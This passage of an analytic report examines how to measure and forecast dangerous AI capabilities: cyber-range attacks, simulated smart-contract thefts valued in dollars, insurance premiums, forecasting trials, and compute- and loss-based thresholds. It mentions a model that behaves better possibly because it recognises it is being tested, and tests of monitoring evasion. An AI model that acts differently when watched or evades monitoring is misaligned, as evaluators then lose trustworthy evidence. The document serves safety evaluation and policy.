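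A zero in units of effect means only that the system achieved nothing in one environment. GPT-5.6 Sol completed nearly all of The Last Ones, so its failure at Zero Energy doesn't show that it is unable to attack networks.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also lists AISI's own caveats about how realistic the test was. The range ran automated protection software, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the set-up gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services as most organisations now do. The models' safeguards were off at AISI's request. The public versions, with safeguards on, would be harder to misuse, and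 the $168 does not include anything an attacker would have to spend to get around them.

Most of these conditions probably made the attack easier, but some may have held the models back. AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the focus of many safety policies. Without further tests, the net effect of these conditions is unknown.

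Some of the realism is missing for practical reasons. A human security team would behave differently from run to run, so it would be harder to tell whether a run failed because of the model or because of an alert defender. At 15.4 hours a run, twelve runs would also take about 185 hours of the team's time. AISI could largely avoid these problems by using an automated defender that always follows the same rules, though the results would then depend on how good that defender was.

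Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds in this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. But all the runs were in the same network, so by Brunswik's reasoning AISI has sampled one situation. We would learn more about companies in general from ten runs in a second network with different defences than from a hundred more in Zero Energy.

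### Thefts valued in dollars

SCONE-bench goes further and measures attacks in dollars. Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues published it with Anthropic in December 2025, so its results predate the models in AISI's test. It covers *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency has a market price, so a simulated theft has a definite dollar value. The AI agents attacked simulated copies of the benchmark's 405 contracts, all of which real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025.

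Together, ten models succeeded against 207 of the contracts, for a simulated total of about $550 million. Many of the original thefts were public knowledge before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen descriptions of them. In a fairer test on 34 contracts that attackers had robbed more recently, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded against 19, worth up to $4.6 million.

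Measuring the dollars stolen shows differences between successful attacks. GPT-5 obtained $1.12 million from one contract, and Claude Opus 4.5 obtained $3.5 million from the same contract. A benchmark that only counted successes would give both models the same score on it.

The same contract shows the main weakness of the unit. Its $3.5 million was about three-quarters of the $4.6 million total, so an agent that succeeded only there would have outscored one that succeeded against all the other 18. Xiao and colleagues reported that the agents' simulated takings had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. But adding this one contract to the other 18 raises the total from $1.1 million to $4.6 million, which is about two doublings. Taking logarithms doesn't help if the analyst adds up the dollars first, because the largest contract still dominates the total.

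An analyst can reduce this problem by reporting the number of successes beside the total and by recalculating the total without the largest case. If the trend remains, it doesn't depend on one lucky find. But leaving out the largest case permanently would be a mistake, because a few very large thefts may also cause most of the real harm.

Xiao and colleagues also ran agents on 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings, and running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476. The comparison between these sums is the most useful result in the study. A rational thief attacks when the expected takings exceed the cost, so the ratio of takings to cost has a natural threshold at 1. This threshold doesn't depend on an analyst's choice or on how long the work would take a person. The ratio was about 1.06, and cheaper computing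 alone would raise it.

### Is twice the effect twice the capability?

Dollars, hours and completed attacks form ratio scales that extend beyond anything a person has done. Both properties are advantages over benchmark scores and human working time. But these units measure an effect, which need not be proportional to the capability that produced it.

Lewis illustrates this with football. The best players can earn many times as much as an ordinary professional and win far more championships, even though Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast or kick the ball ten times as hard. This may be partly because football is a tournament, in which the winners take nearly everything even if they are only slightly better. Theft can work the same way. If two AI agents look for the same flaw and one finds it an hour earlier, that agent can take all the money.

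Conversely, a large gain in capability may have no visible effect because something else is in short supply, such as customers, permission or people to check the work. Lewis notes that while time horizons grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of working programmers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

Despite this, Lewis considers money the least bad measure of AI progress. The amount customers will pay for an upgraded model shows how much the upgrade is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. It is obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but few people know whether to care about an index score of 300. Lewis also expects that most ways AI could transform the world would have drastic economic effects along the way.

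The economic indicators also conflict. Lewis reports that AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is hard to detect. Revenue can rise because investors are subsidising low prices, and employment can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. These figures also record past effects, so they give little warning of a danger that has not yet appeared.

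Lewis advises replacing broad questions about AI capability with specific ones. Someone asking whether AI is a major threat to computer security could look at the number of incidents, the number of newly reported software flaws, results from cyber ranges and the price of insurance against attacks. These measures are all imperfect, but each tracks something people already care about.

Lewis credits Guive Assadi with the idea of using insurance premiums. They have an advantage over test scores because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Leaving aside expenses and profit, a premium is roughly the yearly chance of a loss multiplied by its size, so a company with a 2% chance of losing $5 million would pay about $100,000. Unlike a cyber range, this price reflects real defenders, real networks and what attackers choose to do.

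For the same reason, a premium can't isolate the capability of AI. If attackers used AI to make twice as many attempts and defenders used it to stop half of those that would have succeeded, the company would still pay $100,000, even though both sides had become more capable. Premiums also change with competition between insurers and with what a policy excludes. A policy usually has a maximum payout. If the maximum is $10 million, a $10 billion loss costs the insurer no more than a $10 million one. A premium therefore barely reflects how large the worst losses could be, whereas a single huge theft can dominate a total in dollars.

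## How well each measure forecasts dangerous capabilities

Insurance premiums and the amount of money stolen measure harm that AI can already do. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer or a government also needs a measure that gives some warning.

To forecast dangerous capabilities, a measure has to keep distinguishing between models above today's level. METR's original tasks stopped doing this well in early 2026, when the best systems could complete most of them. Two models have already reached a 100% success rate in AISI's hardest cyber range, so that rate can't distinguish them from stronger models. Adding longer tasks may not help forever. Cotra points out that several people can divide a month-long software project fairly easily, but can't usefully share an hour of debugging. Once AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of copies might manage projects of almost any length,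 and human time would then no longer distinguish them from stronger systems. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

The measure also has to change before the dangerous capability appears. The number of completed attacks stays at zero until a model completes one, but the number of attack stages completed starts to rise earlier.

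Finally, the measure has to predict results it was not fitted to, because AI systems have improved in so many ways at once that almost any two measures look closely related across past models. Anything else that rose over the same period, such as the price of a postage stamp, would look related to them too.

### A fair trial

An analyst could test a measure's predictions as follows:

1. Choose a set of dangerous tasks, such as attacks on simulated networks, and fix the grading, the tools and the computing budget.
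2. Take the models released up to a certain date, and fit a curve that links the measure to their success on these tasks.
3. Use the curve to write down each later model's chance of success on each task before anyone tests it.
4. Make a second set of forecasts from release dates alone.
5. Test the later models and score both sets of forecasts.

A common way to score the forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives success an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If forecasts based on a measure don't score better than forecasts based on release dates, the forecaster could use the dates instead.

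The trial is harder for models that don't exist yet, because the forecaster has to predict a model's score on the measure before using that score to predict success on the dangerous tasks, and either prediction can be wrong.

ADeLe's demand ratings have passed a weaker test than this. They predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks somewhat better than a single difficulty rating did. But the researchers already had other results for the models involved, and they did not choose the benchmarks to measure dangerous capabilities.

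### Six methods compared

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial of six forecasting methods, using 38 models and six general benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next group's scores. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly from the release date or the computing power used in training. The other four first predicted a general capability score and then converted it into a benchmark score. The general score was either an Elo rating from users' votes or the first principal component, the single number per model that best summarises its results on the other benchmarks.

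The table shows the typical error for the best models of their time, in percentage points:

| | From release date | From computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo ratings | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using a general score as an intermediate step cut the error of forecasts from release dates by between a quarter and a third. But forecasts from computing power became much worse when they used Elo ratings as the intermediate step.

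Forecasting through the general score probably helps because the analyst can fit the relationship between general score and benchmark score to all the models instead of only the few best ones. The improvement can't come from extra information about the future. Pimpale and colleagues assume that the general score rises in a straight line over time and that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as the general score rises, which together give the same S-shaped curve over time that the direct method uses.

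Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how AI agents would score on three tests in January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, they expected 54% from a simple agent and 87% from the best-engineered ones. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, they expected 55% and 66% respectively. They expected a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research on which human experts score 1.

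Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the best results at the time. The 87% forecast was therefore about six points too high, which is good for a prediction made almost a year ahead. This doesn't show that using Elo ratings helped, because there was no forecast from release dates alone to compare it with. The 54% forecast is harder to check because it applies to the team's own simple agent, and developers generally publish results from better agents.

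The difference between the two agents matters more for safety than the six-point error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues expected scores to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best agents, but not until January 2028 with the simple one. A developer who used the simple agent's forecast to schedule safeguards could have introduced them almost two years late.

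Some forecasts were too imprecise to plan with. For example, the 95% interval for when AI would match the experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Forecasts that events overtook

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the forecast slightly in case the recent, faster pace continued.

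Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. That release covered more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. The estimate was very uncertain, but of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In March, Cotra guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. By November, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, which is near the top of the January range but well below the March guess.

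Other forecasters have also revised their views. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was causing most of the acceleration. The most bullish of these forecasters had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this in 2027.

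Forecasts about everyday work have instead been too high. Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete for its staff grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Which error is more relevant may depend on the danger. An attacker who breaks into a computer usually finds out at once whether the attempt worked, as on an automatically marked benchmark. Making a biological weapon involves slow laboratory work with ambiguous results, which is more like the everyday research that is hard for models.

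### Forecasting rare outputs

Some dangerous behaviour is so rare that a small test will miss it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict such behaviour without rating how difficult anything is for people or machines. For each query, they estimate the chance that the model will respond with the behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest chance they find tends to rise predictably as they try more queries.

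Suppose the highest chance is 1 in 100,000 among 100 queries, 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries and 1 in 1,000 among 10,000 queries. If the pattern continues, the highest chance among 100,000 queries should be about 1 in 100. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

Small probabilities are hard to estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes queries that produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, a test with 1,000 attempts will produce no harmful answers about 90% of the time, yet a million attempts by users would produce about 100.

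The paper's solution is importance sampling. The evaluator collects answers from a deliberately unsafe model and weights each one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe model's. If the unsafe model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as a ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimate will be too low if the original model is dangerous in a way the unsafe model never is.

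Both methods need a model that already exists, so a developer can use them to anticipate problems with a planned release but not with next year's models. They also estimate how often a model tries to help with something harmful, not whether its help would work.

### Why steady progress can bring sudden success

Suppose a cyberattack has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 0.5% of its attacks, compared with 61% for one that gets each step right 99% of the time. The next table assumes that the error rate at each step halves every six months.

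| Time | Success per step | Complete attacks | Chance of at least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6 months | 95% | 8% | 55% |
| 12 months | 97.5% | 28% | 96% |
| 18 months | 98.75% | 53% | over 99% |
| 24 months | 99.4% | 73% | over 99% |

The improvement at each step is regular, but within a year a ten-run test goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Something like this may have happened in The Last Ones, AISI's earlier cyber range. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in at least one of ten attempts. A measure that counted only complete attacks would have given every earlier model a zero.

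A threshold based on complete attacks may therefore be reached too late. Suppose a developer starts building safeguards when its system completes half of the attacks, and the work takes six months. By the time the safeguards are ready, the system will complete about 73%. A threshold of 95% success per step would have given the developer an extra year. Evaluators can measure success per step by starting the system at each step in turn, including steps it never reaches by itself.

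These calculations assume that one mistake ends the attack. If the system notices each mistake and can retry the step once, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and it completes 61% of attacks instead of 0.5%. A threshold set without accounting for retries would be far too high. Retries help less against a defender who locks the intruder out after the first mistake.

The calculations also assume that errors are independent, but some networks may be much harder for a system than others. If it gets 99% of steps right in half of the networks and 81% in the rest, its average is still 90%, but it completes about 30% of its attacks, nearly all of them in the easier networks. METR's results suggest that errors cluster in this way.

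A high average success rate per step can hide a single step that the system can't do. A system that does 49 steps of a 50-step attack perfectly but can't do the remaining one averages 98% per step, yet never completes the attack. If a new model learns the missing step, success jumps from 0% to 100%. The average would not have predicted that jump, so evaluators need to know how close the system is to completing the hardest step.

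### What developers and governments use as triggers

Some laws apply to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for advanced models at 10²⁶ training operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, and this measure doesn't depend on human ability. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. It has asked since June for a threshold ten times lower.

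Developers' safety frameworks more often refer to people. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. Evaluators compare the two groups' success rates.

Anthropic has tested how well models could substitute for its own AI researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for its successor Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. Because the newer Mythos model scored lower than the older one, it is hard to set a threshold on this test unless we know whether the drop was real or due to chance.

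Outsiders often can't check these judgments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research. Nobody outside the company could fairly evaluate those tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, argues that Anthropic chose the right safety level for the model but that its process for doing so was breaking down.

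### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure with no human reference in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict data they have not seen. The measure is *pretraining loss*, which developers calculate before they train a model further with reinforcement learning:

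loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A model's loss is 0.69 if it gives every correct token a probability of 50%, and zero if it predicts each one with certainty. Perplexity is exp(loss), so it gives the same information. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

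Loss can keep falling until a model has learned every pattern in the data, so it should keep distinguishing between models for a long time. It also gives an early signal because developers can measure it before training ends. Data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models show a sharp change in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The exact shape of the trend is uncertain because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it used only a small amount of test data.

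The safety implications of a given loss are much less clear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, developers would have no good reason to set a limit at one level rather than another.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

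| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

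Loss looks more useful for Anthropic's recent models. 机器之心 gives the loss and index score of seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased, and the correlation between the two is about −0.95. But the models' dates track the index about as well, so these seven models don't show that loss predicts the score better than date does.

Kaplan also worries that a limit would encourage developers to manipulate the number. According to 机器之心, a developer could raise a model's measured loss by changing the training schedule, without making the finished model weaker. This would cost almost nothing because customers don't pay for a low loss. The developer would have to sell a worse product or falsify the results to get a worse index score.

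A limit on pretraining might also push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic gave four of its models an automated test for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it might be in a test, which may be the only reason it behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

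Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. An index that covers several companies would need common testing conditions. Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones, so their scores are not strictly comparable. To measure the pace of research, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the work AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica argues that AI's share of the work and the quality of human oversight deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

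### Whether triggers should refer to people

Officials have good reason to describe triggers in human terms, because their threat models usually start with a human attacker. If the main obstacle to building a weapon is a lack of skill, the important question is how many more people could build one with a model's help. Suppose one novice in 100 would succeed alone and five in 100 would succeed with the model. The number of people who could carry out an attack has then risen fivefold, and nobody could tell this from a loss or index score alone. Legislators can also understand why it is dangerous for a novice to be able to do an expert's work, and can explain it to voters.

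Measuring precisely how much a model helps novices requires many people. If 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it, the success rate doubles, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so the model may not have helped. A larger trial takes longer, and the developer may have a stronger model before it ends.

Human comparisons can also miss a danger entirely. A system might search millions of programs for the same flaw in a day, and no study of novices would reveal this ability. A trigger such as "as capable as an expert attacker" can fail in a similar way, because a system that is bad at one part of the expert's job might never meet it, even if its other skills could cause enormous damage.

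Officials could instead specify the harmful result. For example, a trigger might be that a system can take over a network with certain defences for less than $1,000. This is easy to understand and doesn't require any person to be able to do the same. GPT-6.2 Astra would already have met it in AISI's simulated network, where a successful attack typically cost $168. But GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded there, so tracking only complete attacks would have given no warning. To get advance warning, evaluators would also have to track how reliably each new model completes the separate stages of the attack.
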